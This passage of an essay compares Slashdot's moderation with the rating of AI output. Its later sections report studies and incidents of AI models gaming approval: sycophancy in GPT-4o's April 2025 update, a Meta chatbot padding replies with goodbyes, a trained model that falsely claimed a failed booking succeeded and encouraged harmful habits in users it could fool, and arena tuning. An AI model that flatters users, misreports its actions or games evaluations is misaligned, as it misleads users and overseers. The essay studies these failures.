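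The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated 77% for human researchers by taking scores from researchers in the opposite discussion pair and checking which proposal those scores favoured. A more usual measure, which uses only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

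With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5's 60% was the best result of all the models tested, but it may have been partly luck, since random guessing would score at least that high about 4% of the time. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal fitted it.

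Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But in *TasteVal* (October 2026), the best model did better than human experts at choosing and interpreting experiments. A company therefore has to test a model on the kind of output it will rate, rather than assume it is a good or bad judge in general.

Research proposals are also close to the worst case. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing their scores, so a crowd of strangers would probably struggle too. A model can much more easily check whether an answer contains a broken link or a wrong sum.

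AI raters also have preferences. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. As judges, the newer models had a weaker preference for longer answers but a stronger preference for their own. A company that used a model to rate that model's own output could have every answer rated, but the ratings would tend to be too favorable. Asking the same model a thousand times doesn't help much, since it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

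It makes more sense to use AI raters to decide what people should look at. A model could screen 3.6 billion answers a day and pass the most suspicious 0.1%, or 3.6 million, to people. If 2% of a billion users voted at Slashdot's rate, they could cast four million votes a day, enough to give each of those answers one human vote.

People would also need to check a random sample of the answers the model had let through. If they rated 30,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 was bad, provided they could recognise a bad one. At 3.6 billion answers a day, there could still be up to 360,000 bad answers daily.

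## Bias in honest votes

A larger crowd can rate more output, but extra votes don't correct an error that most voters share. Slashdot's moderators could make such errors without anybody cheating, partly because earlier moderators' tastes influenced who moderated next.

### A pool that chooses itself

Slashdot chose the 400 moderators of March 1999 based on the scores their comments had received from the first 25 moderators. Within days, a reader replying to CmdrTaco's announcement warned that if only fans of the open-source operating system Linux got positive scores, "then you will only have pro-linux moderators, and the cycle repeats".

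Suppose 600 of a site's 1,000 users prefer Linux and 400 prefer Apple, and the first moderators are split the same way. Every user writes one comment, and all the comments are equally good. Each comment goes to one randomly chosen moderator, who approves it only if the writer shares the moderator's preference. The writers of approved comments become the next moderators.

A Linux user then has a 60% chance of approval and an Apple user a 40% chance, so the next pool contains 360 Linux users and 160 Apple users, or 69% Linux. If the site repeats the process, the Linux share rises to 77% and then 84%, although the readership hasn't changed.

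This result assumes extremely partisan moderators, who eventually remove the minority. If moderators have only a mild preference, approving 80% of comments from their own side and 60% from the other, the Linux share rises to about 62% and stays there, which gives the majority a small, stable advantage.

Slashdot was probably closer to the mild case, because its karma test was easy to pass and most votes were positive. The test mainly kept out users whose comments moderators had often voted down, but those users could include someone who kept politely defending an unpopular company.

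The 92% agreement between metamoderators and moderators could reflect real community standards or just a narrow pool. In the partisan example, two randomly chosen moderators would agree about a comment 52% of the time in the first pool and 72% of the time after three rounds, though nobody has become a better judge. A better test would have been to show the same votes to people the rules excluded, such as newcomers and readers without accounts.

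X's Community Notes has had a similar problem. After it tied raters' privileges to agreement with the final verdicts, Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the majority side rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, while the minority's share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The remaining minority raters also moved towards the centre. Existing users shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that people changed how they voted. This differs from the 1999 warning, which was about who got to vote.

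Bias in honest votes can make a site lose disagreement it needs. The share of posts whose first note eventually earned "helpful" status rose by 13.7 percentage points on uncontroversial topics but only 6.5 points on controversial ones.

### Voting against an opinion

Slashdot's guidelines told moderators not to mark a comment down just because they disagreed with it. Some readers thought moderators did so anyway. One complained in the March 1999 thread that moderators were burying criticism of Jon Katz, a Slashdot writer, while baseless attacks on Apple gained points. This reader rewrote one of the buried objections more carefully and it survived, which suggests that people with unpopular opinions could still get a hearing but had to write better than everyone else.

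The logs can't show why a moderator cast a downvote. Metamoderators objected to downvotes much more often than to upvotes. This may be because some downvotes were votes against an opinion, or because downvotes involved harder cases. The list of reasons had no entry for disagreement, so a moderator who broke the rule against downvoting over disagreement had to choose another reason, such as "Flamebait".

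Asking about agreement separately would have been better. Another reader in the 1999 thread suggested several scales, including one for agreement from −3 to 3. The discussion site LessWrong now shows separate scores for karma and agreement, as the post *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment* mentions.

People who rate AI answers need the same distinction. If a chatbot correctly tells a user that a favourite diet doesn't work, the user may press thumbs-down, and training on that vote would encourage sycophancy. Asking "Is this accurate?" and "Did you like it?" separately at least lets the user express annoyance without rating the answer inaccurate, though it won't make them impartial.

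### Following earlier votes

Slashdot's moderators could see each comment's current score, so earlier votes may have influenced later ones, an effect called herding. Lampe and Resnick suspected herding but couldn't distinguish it from a lack of attention.

Suppose a moderator unfairly lowers a good comment from 1 to 0, and it stays there. The other moderators may have set their thresholds at 1 and never seen it, or they may have seen it, taken the 0 as a sign that it was poor, and moved on. The log would look the same in both cases.

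To tell herding from neglect, researchers would need to know which moderators had seen each comment and what score people who hadn't seen the votes thought it deserved. They could then compare equally good comments that the same number of moderators had seen. If an earlier vote still influenced the next one, that would be herding, and Lampe and Resnick thought the only remedy would be to hide earlier votes. Otherwise, directing moderators to neglected comments would be enough.

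Slashdot's rules complicate this test because moderators voted only when they thought a comment's score should change. Earlier upvotes could therefore make another upvote less likely, which could hide any herding.

Some researchers have collected the independent judgments that Lampe and Resnick lacked. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) describes a game designed to find out what people prefer when they can't see a post's votes or ranking on Reddit, a large discussion site. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) reports that the game covered 400 pairs of images and that Reddit scores didn't predict the players' choices very well.

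Voting records alone are less convincing, because a good comment will attract upvotes both early and late. Dev and colleagues tried to solve this problem on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by looking for factors that changed an answer's early votes but could affect its final score only through those votes. They estimated that ordinary regression had overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the influence of the author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. These estimates depend on the factors having no other effect on the score, which researchers can't fully verify.

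### One random vote

An experiment avoids the problem by assigning the first vote at random. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave some new comments on a social news site an upvote and others a downvote, and left a control group alone.

The first person to see a comment with a random upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment. If 5% of first viewers would normally upvote a comment, a 32% increase would make it 6.6%. Later readers didn't correct the random upvote, and after five months these comments had scores 25% higher on average than control comments.

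Random downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also extra upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. Taylor, one of the experimenters, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the two effects cancelled out in the final scores. MIT News quotes Aral's explanation that people are more sceptical of negative influence.

At least part of the effect of the random votes was a change of opinion. More people voted, but the same kinds of people also became more likely to choose an upvote. Taylor reports little evidence that the random votes just attracted more people who would have upvoted anyway.

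The results also varied by topic. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, quotes the finding that upvotes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, with no detectable herding in information technology, economics, general news or "fun". This is mildly encouraging for a technology site like Slashdot, but herding in those topics may have been too small to detect, and many of Slashdot's arguments were about business or politics.

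A larger experiment on Reddit found almost the opposite pattern for comments. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, randomly assigned 93,019 posts and about 96,000 comments to get an upvote, a downvote or no vote. These are the average changes in final score, excluding the experimenters' own votes.

| Random vote | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11.0% | No significant change |
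| Downvote | −5.2% | −37.4% |

The sites' layouts may explain the difference. The site in the 2013 experiment didn't sort comments by popularity, so people could easily find a downvoted comment and correct its score. Reddit ranks comments by score, so a downvote can move a comment to where few people see it. The Reddit figures therefore probably combine herding with a lack of attention, the two causes that Lampe and Resnick couldn't separate. Slashdot's thresholds also hid low-scoring comments, so false downvotes there probably did lasting damage, as on Reddit.

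### Hiding the score

Hiding earlier votes until people have cast their own is the obvious remedy for herding, but it has costs in a public discussion. Reddit lets each community hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 34 programming and data-science communities that hid scores this way with 34 similar ones that didn't.

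In communities with hidden scores, 80% of posts got a reply, compared with 71% elsewhere. Posts there also attracted, on average, more poor replies (0.16 versus 0.10) and fewer blocks of computer code (0.14 versus 0.24). Tausczik and Cupani suggest that visible scores discourage people from joining in but reward those who put in effort.

Communities chose whether to hide scores, so other differences between them may explain some of this. Half of those that hid scores did so for an hour or less, and readers could still sort comments by score, which gave them a good idea of the hidden scores. The study also didn't measure whether the votes became more accurate, which is the main reason to hide scores.

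Hiding scores also keeps voters from countering unfair downvotes. In *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment*, one user objects to hiding scores for this reason. The user often gives a strong upvote to comments that others have unfairly voted down, but wouldn't strongly upvote most of them without seeing the low score.

These drawbacks hardly matter when people rate AI answers for training. A language model doesn't need a visible score to motivate it, and a company can send an answer to new raters even if earlier raters scored it badly. Raters should therefore never see one another's votes before voting. Rescues are unnecessary because the company can combine the independent votes afterwards.

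*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes adjusting votes already cast in public by giving less weight to those that follow the majority and more to those that oppose it. In its example, one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while another gets alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both have a net score of zero, but the method estimates a lower quality for the first answer (−0.146) than for the second (−0.118) because the first answer's downvotes went against a clear majority.

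This requires knowing the order of the votes, which Slashdot's displayed scores didn't preserve. It may also be unfair to excellent answers, since their later upvotes will agree with the majority even if every voter judges independently.

### Length, style and the rater's background

Even raters who can't see earlier votes may share a preference for certain kinds of writing. Lampe and Resnick expected both very long and very short comments to do badly on Slashdot, but only the short ones did. Among otherwise similar comments, the longest tenth (more than 1,089 characters, or roughly 200 words) finished about 0.27 points above those of ordinary length, and the shortest tenth finished 0.29 points below.

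Long comments may have scored higher because they were better, or because moderators mistook length for effort. Which explanation is right matters more for a language model, because training can easily make its answers longer. If raters reward length itself, the model will learn to pad its answers.

A developer can estimate this preference by adding a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula. If *d* is the difference in length between answers A and B, and *c* is how strongly raters favour length, the chance that they prefer A becomes

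1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *cd*)).

Suppose that when two answers are equally good but one is twice as long, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. A new model's answers are always twice as long as its rival's, and they win 65% of comparisons. A 65% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.62 in the formula, of which length accounts for 0.41. The remaining 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of 55%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from length. The formula can also include separate terms for headings, lists and bold type.

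This correction is too harsh if longer answers win because they contain useful details. The strength of the preference for long answers also depends on the raters. Queen and Zou, for example, found that newer AI judges favoured long answers less than older judges did, so a correction estimated from one set of judges may be wrong for another.

Tone can matter as much as length. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) analysed 11 million posts in 100 Reddit communities for *The Language of Approval*, controlling for each author's reputation, the community and the time of posting. They estimated that a standard increase in readability raised a post's odds of a high score by about 40%, while posts full of questions had about 30% lower odds. Tentative language also lowered the odds. They can't rule out causes they didn't measure.

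People wrote these posts, and readers may want something different from an AI model. But if raters of AI answers also dislike hedging, training on their votes would teach a model to sound certain even when it should admit doubt. This is a good reason to check confident answers against known facts instead of relying on votes.

Raters' backgrounds can matter too. In Petrova and colleagues' study, a model's rank differed more between age groups than between political or ethnic groups. De and colleagues found that people on X who rated AI-drafted collaborative notes were more politically polarised than those who rated other notes. They also found that revisions adopting a rater's suggestion improved a note's helpfulness score by 0.034 less if the rater had an extreme viewpoint, and by 0.037 more if the rater was prolific.

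In about 5% of the suggestions, people objected to using AI for notes at all. Someone who feels that way may honestly vote against any AI draft, however accurate, so their vote is a poor guide to the draft's quality.

### Looking for agreement between opponents

The main answer to majority taste is bridging, a way of scoring that favours items with support from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, whose original name was Birdwatch, uses a version that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, developed at Twitter. It predicts each rating with this formula:

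predicted rating = baseline + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline reflects how positive ratings are in general, and the rater's tendency how generous that person is. Viewpoints are positions on a line, positive on one side and negative on the other. If the rater and note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

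The software infers viewpoints from which people tend to like the same notes, without data on anyone's politics. It chooses all the numbers to fit the actual ratings. A note's status depends only on its quality score. A score of at least 0.40 makes a note "helpful", and −0.08 or below makes it "not helpful". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds.

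Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have viewpoint +1 and twenty have viewpoint −1. The baseline is 0.3, and nobody is unusually generous or harsh.

| | Larger camp says "helpful" | Smaller camp says "helpful" | Total "helpful" votes | Note viewpoint | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 15% | 79 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75 | 0 | 0.45 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.95 for the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15 for the smaller one. A simple count of votes favours Note A, but bridging publishes Note B because much of Note A's support comes from the larger camp.

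The real software also penalizes large values for quality and viewpoint, to avoid drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the software attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's quality.

Wojcik and colleagues tested their approach in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw notes selected by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The figure was 22% for notes selected by the older rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Republicans found the bridging notes about 10 points more helpful than notes selected in other ways, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful.

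The 41% figure probably overstates the reduction, because the researchers used the same survey to choose among several scoring methods. In a later survey the reduction was 26%, though notes could be included in that survey with scores too low for publication.

### What bridging gives up

Note A might be more accurate. If the smaller camp rejects a true statement because it is politically inconvenient, the formula counts its votes the same way it would if the note were slanted. Bridging finds statements that both sides accept, so it can miss true statements that one side rejects.

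Bridging also needs many ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With 100 real ratings, Note B's quality score would fall from 0.45 to about 0.41, just enough for X to publish it. With 50 ratings in the same proportions, the score would fall to 0.38, too low to publish.

According to *Needs More Ratings*, another "helpful" rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can even lower the note's quality score, because the software treats the rating as further evidence that the note appeals to one side.

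Notes are less effective when they appear late. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours.

X's software also represents viewpoints along only one line, so it can miss a second division among raters that has little to do with the first. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one line to avoid finding patterns in noise, and expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. The limit could be a problem for rating AI answers, where age may divide raters more than politics does.

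Bridging can't correct a mistake that both camps make, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. It also can't account for the views of people who never got to vote, so it wouldn't have solved Slashdot's problem of a narrow pool of moderators.

After a first round of scoring, the original Community Notes software excluded raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the provisional results, or if too many of their own notes had scored badly. It then rescored everything without them. These filters removed about half the raters, probably including many careless people but also some who had good reasons to disagree.

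### Bridging on AI output

X already applies bridging to text written by AI models. In De and colleagues' data, notes written by AI alone succeeded more often than human notes, so AI writing can win broad support under this method. But very few of the collaborative notes succeeded.

The starting penalty may explain part of that failure. With a baseline of 0.3, a note that everyone rates "helpful" needs about 12 ratings to reach 0.40, and the median collaborative note had five raters. Even with a baseline of zero, a note with five unanimous ratings from people of average generosity would score only about 0.36. A good draft could therefore fail because too few people rated it.

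Bridging is hard to use on ordinary chatbot answers because the software needs several people to rate the same item, and each person to rate enough items to reveal a viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had rated fewer than ten notes. A private answer has only one reader, so a company would have to collect a set of answers and show each one to many raters. It could then train a reward model on the quality scores from bridging instead of the average vote.

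Another option is to apply bridging to the rules a chatbot should follow. A few dozen proposed rules can each get thousands of votes, which is impossible for billions of answers. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) describes online systems in which people vote on one another's statements, and which can use bridging to find common ground. It mentions projects that have used such systems to develop policies on medical advice from AI assistants and on AI governance. Someone still has to check whether the chatbot's answers follow the rules.

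## Writers and models that learn to please raters

Honest votes also change what people write. On Slashdot, writing comments mainly to collect upvotes was known as karma whoring. Even moderators who judged every comment fairly could reward whoever had studied their tastes most closely.

CmdrTaco included a reader's list of tips for raising karma in Slashdot's own guidelines. Some of the tips, such as staying calm and being original, are advice on writing better comments, but others, such as posting early and often, can raise karma without improving the comments. Posting early helps, according to the list, because moderators have to hunt for a late post at the end of a long page.

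### Seven comments in 48 hours

*An experiment*, a post on the blog of the software project TurnKey Linux, describes how Liraz Siri, who usually read Slashdot without posting, put real effort into a comment and saw it go unnoticed. Siri then looked for patterns in highly rated comments and tested those patterns.

Siri found the password to a Slashdot account from 1998. The account had been idle for years, but its low five-digit number marked its owner as an old-timer. A $5 subscription let Siri see most stories a few minutes before other readers. Subscribers couldn't comment until a story went live, but they could write a draft beforehand. The easiest way to a high score was to do a quick Google search and post a few links that added something to the story.

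Six of the seven test comments reached +5 and the other reached +4. Within 48 hours the account's karma rose from neutral to "Excellent", so its later comments started at 2. Siri ended the test there because it was too easy.

Luck is a poor explanation, since few comments in Lampe and Resnick's logs reached 4 or 5. But this was one person using several tactics at once, with no control group, so we can't tell which tactics worked. Early posting has the best support from other evidence, since early comments in the logs were much more likely to get a vote. The old account number may have added nothing. Siri also thought short comments did better, which is inconsistent with the logs.

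This may not have done much harm, because readers got some useful links. But people who wrote something better an hour later lost out, because fewer moderators were looking by then.

### What newcomers learned

Votes might teach people good habits as well as tricks. Lampe and Johnston (2005), in *Follow the (Slash) dot*, looked for evidence of good habits among 11,079 people who opened Slashdot accounts in late 2004. Only 16% of them posted a comment during the five-week study, and more than half of those posted just one.

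Newcomers seemed to need the feedback. In a survey, they were fairly confident that they could write a high-scoring comment, but their confidence was almost unrelated to the scores they got.

Upvotes seemed to encourage newcomers to comment again sooner. Among newcomers who posted twice, the median gap between comments was 4.2 hours if moderators had voted the first one up, 9.8 hours if they had ignored it, and 50 minutes if they had voted it down. Some of the downvoted newcomers may have wanted to redeem themselves, while others may have been posting insults in quick succession. When Lampe and Johnston held other factors constant, an upvote was still associated with a quicker second comment, but a downvote had no clear effect.

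The evidence that votes improved the comments is weaker. Newcomers whose first comment was downvoted usually scored higher on their second, while those whose first comment was upvoted usually scored lower. Learning could explain the rise, but upvotes are unlikely to have taught people to write worse. We would expect both results if first scores were partly luck. Someone who normally writes 1-point comments and happens to get a 3 will probably drop back to 1.

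The most encouraging cases were newcomers who got a downvote and then an upvote. Five of them posted a third comment, and four of those comments were upvoted too. Five people are far too few to prove anything, and Lampe and Johnston warn against strong causal claims and suggest an experiment that would give newcomers controlled amounts of feedback. In their data, votes did more to keep people posting than to improve their writing.

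### Why training goes further

A person who wants karma has to guess what moderators like and test those guesses one comment at a time, over days or weeks. Most people have something they want to say, which limits how much they will change their comments to earn points. What they learn affects only the comments from their own account.

Training tests far more answers than a writer does, and it isn't constrained by a writer's wish to defend their opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot at Meta for about 10,000 steps. If each step used 128 prompts with four candidate answers each, the run compared about five million answers in a day or two, while Siri tried seven comments. When the company releases the model, every user gets the habits it learned in training.

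A small example shows how this can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose a user asks a question that contains a mistake, and the model can either correct the mistake or go along with it. The correction has a quality of 2 and an agreeableness of 0. The agreeing answer has a quality of 1 and an agreeableness of 3. The reward mixes the two features:

reward = quality + *w* × agreeableness.

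The correction earns 2 whether *w* is 0.3 or 0.5, but the agreeing answer earns 1.9 when *w* is 0.3 and 2.5 when it is 0.5.

Developers usually train for a high reward while penalising the model for drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this kind of training. In the example, it follows a simple rule:

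new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(*k* × *g*).

Here *g* is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and *k* is how strongly training pushes the model toward higher reward. Suppose the model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 4.

| How hard training pushes (*k*) | Agrees with the mistake if *w* = 0.3 | Agrees with the mistake if *w* = 0.5 |
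|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 18% | 29% |
| 4 | 14% | 65% |
| 10 | 8% | 97% |

A small change in *w* reverses the direction of training, and harder training then makes the result more extreme. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that only 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, but hard training on those preferences produces a model that agrees 97% of the time.

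The same training does much less harm to a model that rarely goes along with the mistake to begin with. If the model did so only once in 1,000 answers, training at *k* = 4 would raise that to about seven in 1,000.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers generated many new answers to those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased. On the other questions, where the correcting answers scored higher, the same procedure reduced it.

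The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the example with *w* = 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would close the gap and leave the model agreeing 20% of the time, as before. But the software has to recognise when the user is wrong and when the answer agrees, which is difficult if either is only implied.

They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that match it. If they are right, Slashdot's ban on moderating a discussion you had joined would suit AI training better than thumbs-up buttons.

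Independent raters would help with that, but they wouldn't correct a bias that most raters share, such as a liking for agreeable answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that working under the same conditions can also give raters the same biases.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

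The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This resembles raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example, although OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used.

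In OpenAI's early assessment, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one possible cause of the sycophancy. Each change to the model had looked beneficial individually, but may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares results from groups of users given different versions, and the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call".

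The A/B test was a weak safeguard because thumbs were among the things OpenAI measured in such tests. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better. The testers were more useful because they judged the model by something other than clicks.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

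OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try new versions early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it won't help with flattery they keep enjoying.

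### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta is cleaner evidence than the GPT-4o case, because they changed only the weight on user feedback. Users of Meta's chatbot could mark an answer with a heart, called a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

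| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version kept wishing them a fantastic day. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. *CharacterFlywheel* had raised a similar concern that training on thumbs would discourage clarifying questions.

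A more accurate reward model wouldn't have solved this, because hearts were a poor measure of a good answer. The model already predicted hearts very well. When Han and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of ten earlier tests on real users, the correlation was 0.95.

Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. That seems too small a gain to justify a 16% drop in helpfulness, although the helpfulness score came from another reward model, not from users. Han and colleagues thought the version with a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. It avoided the endless farewells but still wrote "bye" nearly three times as often as the original.

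### Pleasing the few who can be fooled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues explored how bad this could get in an older experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used the KTO method to train small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users tended to react badly to news of an error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

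In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded replies that encouraged the habit. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original, because the tests didn't resemble the conversations in which the trained model misbehaved.

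Everyone on Slashdot saw the same comment, so one that flattered 2% of readers and appalled the rest would soon get downvotes. A chatbot can give each user a different answer in private, so it can flatter the 2% without the other 98% seeing.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training data, but this helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. They also used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

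The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble, and no real users took part. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted deception, but not how often this happens in practice.

### When raters can't check

Paid raters can also reward answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story and ten to judge a computer program. They approved noticeably more of the trained model's answers, but hardly any more were correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

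*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on these figures. It reports that the software cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the model, and that in more than 85% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The software also gave the reward model no part of the story.

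When they fixed this and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they restored the cuts, the newer model learned little beyond guessing. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people, so they haven't shown that the original effect was entirely an error. But the reported effect was probably much too large, and it shouldn't be quoted as typical of ordinary training.

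Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. One of them, Carroll, was also one of the two lead researchers on the experiment with simulated users.

The faulty set-up is still worth studying, because crowds often rate answers in similar conditions. If a model can't find the right answer and its raters can't check what it gives them, training can do little more than make the answer sound more convincing. A company that asks people to rate a summary should therefore show them the original document and give them time to read it.

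### Tuning for the arena

Developers also tune models for the public sites that rank them. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena later complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The customised model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AiNews reported that the ordinary version, which people could download, ranked below several older rivals on the site, including GPT-4o.

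*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. The site let developers test variants anonymously and didn't require them to publish every score. Singh and colleagues object that a developer can enter many variants and publish only the best score, which will partly reflect luck.

They demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Their simulations suggested that private testing could add much more, but they report inconsistent gains of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

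Arena replied that any developer could test variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would fade as new votes arrived. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the larger figures came from an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores varied.

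A rough calculation supports the site on this point. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about six points. The luckiest of 50 identical models will score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high on average. That can change a close ranking, but it is far less than 100 points.

But luck is the smaller problem. Variants usually differ, and the winner may be the one that best suits the site's visitors. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena fairly objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided those wins, but the model still got much better at arena-style prompts with no improvement in its measured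 knowledge.

Both sides have a stake in the rankings. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models in them, and Arena depends on developers taking part. The two sides also disagree about what the votes are for. According to The Decoder, Arena's team said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". But Maverick's emoticons are a sign that visitors' votes don't always track the quality of the answers, so optimizing for those preferences may not always be good.

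If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena said it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Fresh votes correct for luck, but they come from the same kind of visitor, so a model tuned to please those visitors will keep its lead. Singh and colleagues would limit the number of private variants and make developers publish every score. Those rules would expose a developer that tested many variants to find a good score, but they wouldn't stop one from training its released model on the same visitors' preferences.

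## Dishonest votes

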